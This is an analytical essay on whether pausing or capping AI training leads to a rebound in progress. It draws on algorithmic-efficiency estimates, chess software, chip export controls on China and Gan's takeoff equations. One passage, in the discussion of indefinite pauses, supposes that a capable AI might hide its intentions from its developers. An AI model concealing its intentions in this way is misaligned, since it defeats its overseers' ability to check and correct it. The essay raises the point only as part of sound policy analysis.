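The latest direct measurement, by Patel and Han in September 2026, implies far less algorithmic progress under a cap than the usual 27-fold estimate. But it comes from tiny runs on fairly easy questions, and a cap near today's frontier would permit much larger runs. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year compounds to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold after three years.

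Which rate of algorithmic progress to use also depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. Developers catch up quickly partly through distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute, but as Epoch AI observes, it cannot take them beyond the strongest model that anyone has trained. In a worldwide pause, nobody would be training a stronger model to distill from. Catch-up rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how soon small developers could match the strongest existing models, but they overstate how fast the best model allowed under the cap would improve.

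*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar split in 809 models released up to March 2025. At the frontier, greater compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Yet among the ten major developers, the compute needed for a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. Under a fixed cap, known dangerous capabilities could therefore become achievable for small developers while the frontier advanced much more slowly.

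### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess provides a longer record of how far software can reduce the need for hardware. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post from August 2020, tried to find the slowest computer on which a modern program could play at Kasparov's level.

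The program, Stockfish 8, played about 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. The author slowed it by limiting how many positions it could examine, then matched each limit to the speed of real processors. Stockfish needed 68 million instructions per second to reach Kasparov's rating, and a 1994 desktop computer with a 486 chip could run 70 million. With the right software, an ordinary computer sold three years before the match could have played as well as the champion.

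The author estimated the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the estimate in 2021. The gap narrowed on still older machines, since a very slow computer can't do much with any program. Leela Chess Zero, which is based on neural networks, did worse than Stockfish on old hardware and needed about twice the compute to reach the same rating. The benefits of better chess software, like those of the Transformer, depend on the scale at which it runs.

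Chess programmers took about two decades to achieve that gain of 100 to 1,000 times, or roughly 25 to 40 percent a year. Language models have improved faster, even on the lowest estimate. Stockfish's programmers also worked without a cap. They could test their ideas on modern machines, and with only 1994 computers they might have found the same methods much later or missed some altogether. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much a good algorithm can get from old hardware than of how soon people confined to old hardware would find it.

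### What better methods add to the rebound

If the limit on run size in the earlier example lasts three years, the developer whose chips double every six months ends up with 64 times as many chips. Suppose algorithms also become 27 times as efficient, equally at every scale. If the limit is a fixed amount of compute, the developer uses the better algorithms all along, and lifting the limit raises its effective compute 64-fold. If regulators instead hold capabilities constant, lifting the restriction raises effective compute by 64 × 27, or about 1,700-fold. The developer ends up with the same effective compute in both cases, but the jump is larger when capabilities have been held constant.

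The larger jump would be about 250-fold at Patel and Han's rate and 64,000-fold at Epoch AI's. The low figure leaves out methods that help only in large training runs. The high figure comes from a period when compute was growing and developers could use ever stronger models to make training data, which a strict pause would prevent. A jump of around 1,700-fold, or 3.2 orders of magnitude, is a reasonable middle case. Algorithms contribute a little less than half of that on a logarithmic scale.

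Scale dependence reduces this sum by limiting what researchers find during the restriction. An important method may look unremarkable in a small run, so Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to hinder discovery as well as use. Byrnes suggests that the error corrected by the Chinchilla laws survived until 2022 partly because it mattered little in smaller runs, and partly because exposing it took many expensive ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which capabilities stagnate when compute stops growing if algorithms favour scale, though a long constraint might redirect research towards methods that suit small runs. But scale dependence also makes the jump larger when the restriction ends, because scale-dependent methods then save more compute than the small tests indicated.

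A lower cap slows discovery more. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would still allow experiments ten million times larger than the biggest that Gundlach and colleagues ran. Barnett's GPT-2 cap would restrict experiments far more.

Some savings will disappear when developers try them at full size. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI). The evidence on optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, is mixed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the advantage of the best new optimizers over the standard one shrank from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold as models grew from 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady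 advantage of about 1.4-fold over a similar range when researchers choose the settings correctly for each size. Developers coming out of a pause would have to do a lot of this retuning.

Companies could also do other preparation in advance. Patel and Han think better model recipes have been valuable mainly because they make very large runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Many of the innovations on Barnett's list that took almost no compute serve the same purpose. Engineers can test these briefly on a large cluster without completing a forbidden run. A company can therefore prepare for runs 64 times as large under a limit on run size, but a limit on total chips makes that much harder.

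Better methods also reduce the compute needed to run models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms make inference about three times as efficient each year, so after three years the same chips might run 27 times as many copies of a model of given ability. Some of those copies could do AI research. However, Byrnes attributes most of this trend to distilling ever better frontier models, and gains from that source would begin to run out during a pause.

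A cap on research compute slows algorithmic discovery. If we ignore the growth in chips, the cut in Larsen and Dean's example would roughly halve the speed of a company's research. Algorithms that would otherwise have tripled in efficiency each year would improve about 1.7-fold a year, and the gain over three years would be about fivefold instead of 27-fold.

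## How fast progress catches up when a restriction ends

Spare chips and untried methods make a sudden advance possible, but developers still have to use them to train a model. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, describes two simple scenarios that mark the extremes of what might happen. The developer either resumes progress at its old rate or jumps to an underlying curve that kept rising during the pause.

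The two pictures soon give very different results. Suppose a developer's chips keep doubling every six months during a two-year limit on run size. If its runs then grow at the old rate from the limit, its largest run a year later is 4 times what the limit allowed. If they jump back to the original curve, its largest run is 64 times the limit, the same as if there had been no limit. Which picture is right also determines whether a company that pauses alone loses its lead for good or can win it back.

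### Whether developers can skip the runs in between

Stein-Perlman suggested a thought experiment for judging how quickly a paused developer could catch up. Suppose someone in 2018 had done a training run as large as GPT-4's. If the model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then capability depends mainly on the size of the run, and a paused developer's capabilities can jump as soon as it has the chips. If the model would have been much weaker, then developers in 2018 lacked something besides chips.

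A model trained in 2018 would surely have been much weaker than one trained with the same amount of compute in 2023. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, compute went about 240 times as far in 2023 as in 2018. But this doesn't establish how fast progress would catch up after a cap on the size of training runs, because researchers keep finding better algorithms under a cap. A better test would measure how much developers learn only by doing the intermediate-sized runs that a cap would prevent.

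The closest thing to such a test is the history of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which bought enough computing power for very large training runs within two years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 24 times as many as GPT-4 and more than seven times as many as GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, GPT-4 scored about 126, Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. A newcomer with enough chips could therefore get most of the way to the frontier, but it got less out of its compute than a more experienced company. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the two companies differed in much besides experience, so this is only weak evidence for something between the two pictures.

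A full catch-up is also unlikely because, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, AI progress helps produce further AI progress, so the underlying curve would rise more slowly during a pause. The lack of better AI tools matters more as AI does more of the research. A company that used the same model throughout a two-year pause would also have had the same AI research assistants, which would otherwise have kept improving.

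### How long it takes to use what has built up

When a government lifts a limit on the size of training runs, companies can move chips they already run from serving customers to research within a day, but when it lifts a ban on building data centres, developers still have to build them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long each kind of expansion takes.

| What the developer needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
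| A modest number of rented chips | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of new chips | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre, drawing over a gigawatt | 1–3 years |
| A large power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new, leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lifting a limit on total chips could start to have an effect within six months if developers had put up buildings and secured electricity while they waited, and after a year or more if they had not. If a limit on chip production were lifted, the extra chips would take two to five years to arrive, and people would see the factories being built in the meantime.

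Build times vary widely between projects. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, is likely to take four or five years. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI chose the low end of that range because it thought demand from AI would remove some obstacles. It also thought a concerted national effort could shorten these times further, and that developers could apply for permits before they had the money.

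Investors also add delays. In early 2024, Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure met with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to fund growth in roughly tenfold steps and to see the returns from each step before funding the next. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute would lengthen lead times by about a year, which would slow growth even without a cap. Investors' caution would also slow the rebound after a ban on new chips or construction, but it would matter much less after a limit on run size, since they would already have paid for the chips.

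What remains in that case is the work of training. A large run takes months, and further training and testing follow it. The more serious risk is that methods tested only in permitted runs will fail in much larger ones, which is a reason to scale up gradually. How gradually makes a great difference. Suppose each new model takes five months from preparation to final tests, and a developer comes out of the two-year limit with enough chips for a run 16 times as large as before. A single step takes five months and two fourfold steps take ten. Four doublings take 20 months, nearly as long as the 24 months in which the developer would normally have grown 16-fold. (The developer goes on buying chips all this time, so it would still have some catching up to do.)

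RobertM expects something like the slow version, arguing in *Against "argument from overhang risk"* that many of the steps have to happen one after another, so developers may need almost as long to work through an overhang as they would have needed without a pause. If the most important safety research happens in the last couple of years before superhuman AI, a rebound shortens the time for it only if developers use up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

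On the numbers above, catching up in one or two steps would be fast enough to cause that harm, but taking four would not. Developers would have good reasons to take fewer, larger steps. They could practice on big clusters during the limit, and a company that moved cautiously would risk losing to a faster one. One of RobertM's readers also pointed out that a limit on the largest runs gives newer companies time to learn what the leaders already know, so more companies might be ready to race when it ended.

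### Sudden ends, phased ends and no end at all

Progress would probably rebound fastest after a limit with a known expiry date, because developers could have clusters, power contracts and tested code ready for the day it expires. They would be less prepared for a surprise repeal, although governments might repeal the limit because of a war or a rival's breakthrough, and would then want progress to resume quickly.

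Phasing out the limit gives regulators some control over how fast progress catches up, but only if they raise the limit faster than the chips accumulate. At the end of the two-year limit, the developer has chips for a run 16 times the legal size, and its stock doubles every six months. If the limit also doubles every six months, the gap never closes. If the limit doubles every three months, the gap closes after two years, and if it doubles every two months, after one year. Regulators who want the overhang to shrink gradually must therefore keep some restriction in force long after they begin to relax it, despite pressure to end it early. Stein-Perlman likewise preferred a gradually rising limit, or safety audits of large runs, to a limit that simply disappears.

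Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who studied the compute needs of past innovations) worried that a pause might never end. In a 2023 essay, he put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 percent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no predictable end that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it; American nuclear power, for example, has hardly grown since 1990. Or they might keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a programme to close every reactor.

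Barnett thought a pause on AI was especially likely to be extended repeatedly. A capable AI might hide its intentions, so developers might be unable to prove that a new system was safe even after decades of trying. The overhang would be another reason to extend the pause, because the longer it lasted, the larger the jump people would expect at the end and the less willing governments would be to permit that jump. They might then keep renewing the pause or relax it very slowly.

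If Barnett is right about this, fear of a rebound makes a sudden rebound less likely but leads to a very long pause. Barnett thought the harms of such a pause would probably outweigh its benefits. They include lost prosperity and medical progress, and perhaps a global police state to enforce the ban.

Some pauses in Barnett's survey did not last. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combined genes from different organisms. Barnett counted the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as lasting because a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, and the nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

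AI would also be harder to hold back permanently than cloning, because a country that ignored the pause could become very rich. Barnett compared the problem to that of tax havens, which governments have tried and failed to eliminate. Enforcement would also get harder over time, because the price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, it would be back to its earlier price within about a decade, and the pause could end through evasion even if no government repealed it.

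### The search for overhang in other technologies

If overhangs usually cause rebounds, there should be examples in the history of technology. In 2023, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which something external, such as a law or a war, halted progress in a technology while an important input kept improving, and progress was unusually fast once the obstacle was gone. He excluded technologies that stalled because their own problems were hard to solve.

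Heninger concluded that technologies other than AI do not develop overhang. He examined several hundred graphs, mainly from a database of costs and output for 135 technologies and from 21 historical case studies, looking for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and a jet-powered car set the record for the first time that year. Extremely rapid gains over the next two years brought the record almost back to its old trend, and then progress stopped again. The rebound was real but slow to begin. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958,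 and the first jet-powered record came about five years later. Few people cared enough to spend much on the problem, and Heninger thought a more important technology would probably have got its equivalent of the jet engine sooner.

Other graphs that seemed to show catch-up had different explanations. The capacity of optical cables stalled because a new generation of cable needed three technical advances at once, and then it caught up with its trend. Particle accelerators have progressed in similar bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. American Prohibition was a real ban that was fully reversed, and industrial methods improved greatly while it lasted. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

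A reader suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as a possible example of overhang. The treaties restricted battleships until the system collapsed in 1936. Heninger found figures for total tonnage that seemed to show overhang in the US Navy and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mixed warships with support vessels and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

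The reader still defended the example, pointing out that American tonnage had risen nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945 on those same figures, and that designers had greatly improved aircraft during the years when few ships were built. The naval writer replied that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. The case is therefore poor evidence that unused inputs alone cause a rebound. It is more useful as a warning about pauses that end in a crisis, because the crisis also brings a large increase in funding.

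Heninger offered several reasons why overhang might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the coalition that passed it usually survives while the banned industry grows weaker. When the moratorium on recombinant DNA ended, for example, strict guidelines replaced it. A ban also destroys the excitement that draws money and talent to a new field. Investors may return quickly, but researchers who have changed careers take longer. Finally, a pause may reduce demand for inputs such as compute, which would slow their improvement. Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all.

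A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that the comparison overlooks how AI differs from most technologies. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so a pause stops that research and nothing accumulates. AI may instead be limited by compute, which gets cheaper even when no one is training frontier models.

The evidence on AI supports this reply, at least in part. Mertens and colleagues found that greater compute explains most of the difference in performance among frontier models. Demand for compute also depends less on frontier research than it did in 2023. In the case of the land speed record, the only one in which Heninger found a rebound, jet engines kept improving because airlines and air forces bought them, and racing cars were a negligible part of the market. Similarly, by the end of 2025, at least three-quarters of AI chips had uses that would survive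 a halt to frontier research. AI under a limit on the size of training runs would therefore resemble the land speed record more than Heninger's other cases.

Heninger's "no" also rests on few relevant cases. He surveyed several hundred graphs, but very few of the technologies they cover had gone through an external pause that later ended completely while their main input kept improving. Of the three most relevant cases, one shows a partial rebound and the other two lack reliable data. His survey is good evidence that such pauses are rare and that governments rarely lift them all at once, but much weaker evidence about what happens to progress when they do.

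### US chip controls on China

US restrictions on selling AI chips to China are a more recent but imperfect comparison. They limit the chips Chinese developers can buy, while American developers continue to advance. Chips therefore do not accumulate in China as they would under a limit on the size of training runs, but money, buildings, electricity supply and better algorithms still can.

The United States imposed the first broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, with the combined computing power of only 224,000 H100s. That comparison understates their value, because the H20's large memory bandwidth arguably made it better than the H100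 for running models.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the smuggled chips are equivalent to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around two million H100 equivalents.

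In late 2025 the US government agreed to loosen the controls and let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

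This was partly because the two governments had set incompatible conditions. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing also wanted the companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

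Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that was 80,000 to 96,000 chips. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the sales added only 4 or 5 percent to China's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations had considered a scenario in which the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, and the quarter's sales were about 3 percent of that.

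A rule that took effect on November 19 then tightened the restrictions further. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, including those abroad, that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for chip exports to several countries through which chips might reach China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

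Chinese models, meanwhile, stayed fairly close to American ones.

| Period | Chinese developers' compute | Lag behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025, under tightening controls | A falling share of the world's total | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| First half of 2026, H200 sales approved | Very few H200s delivered | About 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| July and August 2026 | Approved deliveries begin in August | A few months after the release of Kimi K3 |
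| Late 2026 | A small addition, then a halt and tighter rules | Too early to show any effect of the new chips |

These lags come from different measures. The seven-month average is from Epoch AI's index. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a US government testing centre, where the model scored lower on private tests than in DeepSeek's own results, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The last figure comes from a DW news summary. Other measures suggest near parity. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top US and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). A small gap in test scores can still take many months to close, particularly on tests that the best models have nearly mastered.

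Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to judge how close a model is to the frontier. Its developer, Moonshot AI, published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The Decoder reported that days before K3's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had said Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier.

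The loosening cannot explain Kimi K3, because Moonshot announced the model in July, before the approved deliveries began. Models trained on those chips would take months to appear. The H200 episode is therefore almost no evidence of how fast developers progress once they have more compute, but it does show that lifting a restriction can be slow and incomplete. More than half a year passed between American approval and sizeable deliveries, the buyers' government imposed new limits, and the opening lasted only a few months.

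The steady lag is better evidence of how a follower can keep up with less compute. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147 for Grok 4, using roughly a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Chinese companies have worked hard on efficiency. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described their heavy use of mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and DeepSeek's method for handling long inputs with less compute.

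But followers can also copy leaders by reading their papers, training on their outputs and, according to American accusations, stealing their intellectual property. In theory, this lets followers use less of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI checked the accounts of two Chinese developers and found that MiniMax devoted a relatively large share of its research compute to final training runs, as expected of a follower, but Z.ai did not.

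Several other things complicate the comparison. Smuggled and rented chips weakened the controls, as did purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip. Chinese chips have partly replaced American ones, although Epoch AI describes their software as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for some years. Epoch AI's measurements of the lag begin in 2023, after the first controls, so there is no comparable figure from before them. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have drawn level or been just as far behind.

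Chinese developers now reach each American level of capability about seven months late. If American developers paused and Chinese developers did not, seven months would be a rough estimate of the catch-up time. If a worldwide pause stopped everyone from going beyond the frontier but let trailing developers reach it, two years would give Chinese companies ample time to catch up. They would then have no stronger model to copy, so when the pause ended, their smaller stock of chips would hold them back more than it does now.

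## How quantitative models represent a pause and its rebound

There is no clean historical example of an AI pause that later ended, so estimates of the rebound have to come from models. The most explicit is Gan's model of the takeoff period. Its equations can be solved by hand, so it is easy to see where the rebound comes from and which assumptions change its size.

### Gan's equations

The model follows one company, whose compute K grows exponentially:

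K(t) = K₀e^(Gt)

Here t is the number of months since the start of the takeoff period, and G is the growth rate. The company gives a share x of its compute to capability research. In Gan's scenario x is one half, safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Capability F then rises from 0 to 1 at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

As in the earlier example, research productivity φ rises tenfold over the climb and the research elasticity ε is 0.5. Because compute and productivity both grow, the company needs 15 months to get halfway but less than three to cover the other half.

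Gan takes several judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, namely the 18-month takeoff, the one year a rival would need to catch up with a halted frontier, the number of frontier companies (three), and the probabilities of catastrophe with and without regulation. Only the takeoff length affects the dates below. Gan chose the elasticity, the tenfold gain in productivity and the division of compute as illustrations. Nobody has measured any of these for the takeoff period, which has not happened yet.

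### What a pause does to the dates

Research capacity, (xK)^ε, grows at the rate g = εG. With compute doubling every six months and an elasticity of 0.5, it doubles every year. Rearranging the speed equation puts capability on one side and time on the other:

dF/φ(F) = (xK₀)^ε × e^(gt) dt

The left side is the research work needed for a small gain in capability. This work depends on the capability the company has reached but not on the date. The right side is the work the company does in a short time. The total work from the start to month t is proportional to e^(gt) − 1.

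Now suppose the company stops capability research at month z and resumes d months later, with its compute growing all the while. The pause costs it the work it would have done in those months, which on the same scale is

C = e^(g(z+d)) − e^(gz)

The company has to make up that work before it can reach any later milestone. If it would have reached the milestone at month t₀ without a pause, it now gets there at month tₚ, where

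e^(g·tₚ) = e^(g·t₀) + C

Research productivity cancels out because it is the same at a given capability with or without a pause. So two people who disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research, but agree that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, will get the same end date after a pause.

When capacity doubles yearly, e^(gt) is 2^(t/12). A twelve-month pause at the start gives C = 2 − 1 = 1, so the takeoff ends at month 23.2, about five months late, after 11.2 months of active development, as found earlier. If the pause starts at month 12 instead, C = 4 − 2 = 2. This raises the value of e^(gt) at which the takeoff ends from 2.83 to 4.83, which is reached near month 27.3. When the company resumes at month 24, it has 3.3 months of work left, instead of the 6 months it had left when the pause began.

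| Capability | Month reached, no pause | Twelve-month pause at the start | Twelve-month pause at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.0 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 18.4 | 11.0 |
| 0.50 | 15.1 | 21.1 | 25.6 |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| 1.00 | 18.0 | 23.2 | 27.3 |

The company falls a full year behind at the first milestone after the pause and then gains ground. An early pause leaves it more time to do so. The lost work is also quick to replace, because the skipped year would have been the company's slowest and it makes up the loss at the end, when it has several times as much research capacity. With a pause at month 12, the company loses twice as much work and has little time to recover.

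The same formula gives the size of the rebound. At any milestone after the pause, the company moves 1 + C/e^(g·t₀) times as fast as it would have at that milestone without a pause. Both pauses double the company's speed at the restart, but at the end of the takeoff it is still 1.7 times as fast after the late pause, compared with 1.35 times after the early one. A late pause therefore causes more delay but also shortens the final stretch more. The climb from capability 0.5 to 1 takes 2.9 months without a pause, 2.1 after the early pause and 1.7 after the late one.

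Because C is always positive, every pause in this model makes AI reach milestones later than it otherwise would have, though overhang makes up some of the lost time. A longer pause also shortens the takeoff itself. A six-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff by 2.4 months and leaves 14.4 months of active development. A two-year pause delays the end by 12.5 months and leaves 6.5 months of development. A three-year pause delays it by 21.6 months and leaves 3.6.

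Later months of a pause also add more delay than early ones. The first month delays the end of the takeoff by only about 11 days, because compute growth soon makes up most of the loss. By the end of a three-year pause, another month delays it by about 25 days. Long pauses should therefore be more efficient than short ones for people who want a later date, but worse for people who want a slow takeoff.

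### Extending the formula to a partial cap

Many proposals would cut capability research without stopping it. Gan gives a formula for a permanent cut but not for a temporary one. The extension below is not in Gan's paper, but it follows from the same equation.

Suppose that for d months from month z, a cap leaves the company with a fraction m of its normal research capacity. If the cap cuts research compute to a fraction q of its usual level, then m = q^ε. The company now loses only (1 − m)C of work, so for milestones it reaches after the cap ends,

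e^(g·tₚ) = e^(g·t₀) + (1 − m)C

For milestones it reaches while the cap is in force,

e^(g·tₚ) = e^(gz) + (e^(g·t₀) − e^(gz))/m

When m is zero, the first equation reduces to the pause formula. If the cap starts at month 0 and never ends, the second equation reduces to Gan's own formula for a permanent cut. In Gan's example of such a cut, from 50 percent of compute to 7.7 percent, the takeoff ends at month 30.

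The cut in Larsen and Dean's example, from 64 percent of compute to 15 percent, leaves the company with 48 percent of its research capacity. If the cap lasts for the first year of the takeoff, the takeoff ends at month 20.9, a delay of 2.9 months. A full pause would delay it by 5.2 months, so a cap that removes about half of the research capacity causes a little more than half of the delay.

The rebound is also smaller than after a full pause. Research speed doubles when the cap ends, the same increase that overall compute growth produces over a year-long pause. But the company has kept making progress under the cap and has reached a capability of 0.12, which it would have reached at month 6.8 without the cap. It is only 1.35 times as fast as it would have been at that capability without the cap, whereas a full pause would have made it twice as fast. The jump in speed on the day the cap ends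 therefore greatly overstates the rebound.

If the same cap starts at month 12, the company completes the takeoff at month 22.7, before the cap expires at month 24. Halving the speed of research so late in an accelerating process delays the end by less than five months, and there is no rebound because the takeoff is already complete when the cap ends.

### What the model leaves out

In Gan's equation, algorithms don't improve during a pause. Research productivity depends only on the company's best model, which stays the same until research resumes. If researchers did find new methods during a year's pause, together worth the first six months of normal progress, and the company could use them on the day it restarted, the takeoff would end 3.3 months late instead of 5.2.

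In the model, compute also grows at the same rate whether the company is racing, paused or capped. If demand weakened, as RobertM expects, the company would resume with fewer chips. Gan notes that a company held to a small research share might instead invest more to restore its speed. The table shows how these and other changes affect a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff.

| Assumption changed | End without a pause (month) | End with a pause (month) | Delay (months) | Active development (months) |
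|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| Takeoff lasts 9 months at full speed | 9 | 17.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed | 36 | 38.0 | 2.0 | 26.0 |
| Research elasticity of 0.3 | 18 | 25.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Research elasticity of 0.7 | 18 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold a year throughout | 18 | 24.6 | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| Compute doubles only once during the pause | 18 | 26.4 | 8.4 | 14.4 |
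| Compute stands still during the pause | 18 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Methods found during the pause are worth six months of progress | 18 | 21.3 | 3.3 | 9.3 |

The effect of an early pause on the end date depends heavily on the length of the takeoff. In a slow takeoff, the effect is small because the company does most of its research long after the pause is over. The AI Futures Project forecasts that Gan cites have median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months, but their slow tails extend to between 3.6 and 15.5 years.

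Whether the company keeps buying chips during the pause matters even more. If its compute stays fixed, the company resumes exactly where it stopped, and the whole takeoff happens a year later, with no rebound. Gan uses this kind of pause elsewhere in the same paper to set the productivity of safety research. It delays the most powerful AI by twelve months, while a pause with the same length and start date in which chip purchases continue delays it by five. A claim about the effect of a pause is therefore of little use unless it specifies whether chip purchases continue.

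The company in the model also restarts at full speed, without first preparing clusters or retraining its methods for larger runs. Three months of preparation would effectively lengthen the pause to 15 months, and the takeoff would end at month 24.9. Gan leaves rivals out of the equations and assumes that the company obeys the rule. A company could also avoid the rebound by resuming with a smaller share of its compute in research, an option Gan uses to study how pauses affect the risk of catastrophe.

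### A model of pools that run down

A pause can also change takeoff speed even if compute doesn't grow during it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, written by a LessWrong user as part of the 2023 debate on pausing, treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as three pools of possible improvement, which developers use up as they make AI more capable. Capability, measured in factors of ten, is the sum of the improvements made so far from all three pools.

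The takeoff starts when that sum reaches a fixed level, equivalent to 10³⁶ operations, and ends when the pools are empty. Its speed at the start is

speed = sum over the three pools of (initial size × share remaining × rate of use)

Before the takeoff, developers use up the same small percentage of each pool per year. Once the takeoff begins, that basic rate is multiplied by 100 and then divided by a delay, which depends on how long the resource takes to build or upgrade. A new supercomputer takes many months to build, while software can be changed quickly.

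Because the takeoff starts at a fixed level, developers who have drawn less from one pool by then must have drawn more from the others. If algorithm research is paused, they reach that level mainly with money and better chips, so the software pool is unusually full when AI begins to do the research. The takeoff is then faster, because the software pool is the largest and the one developers can drain fastest.

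Under the post's assumptions, larger training budgets also make AI use up the software pool faster. Its scaling rules imply that a hundredfold increase in spending goes into a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data. The supercomputer that trained it can then run ten times as many copies. The post also assumes that a hundred times as many copies produce only ten times as much research, because copies of the same researcher have overlapping ideas. Together, these assumptions make the rate at which AI uses up the pool proportional to the fourth root of spending, so a hundredfold larger budget would use it up 3.2 times as fast.

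The post modeled a pause on software indirectly, by simulating developers drawing on the investment pool three times as fast before the takeoff, which it treated as having a similar effect. The peak speed rose from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year, or from 25.5 to 28 without the extra copies. These speeds are far too high to be forecasts, and the post describes them as illustrative. Most of the increase from 24 to 52 depends on the fourth-root rule, which is based on rough guesses about how well many copies of a researcher work together. Raising investment growth in Tom Davidson's more detailed takeoff model produced a trend in the same direction, though the post says this is far from confirming its own model.

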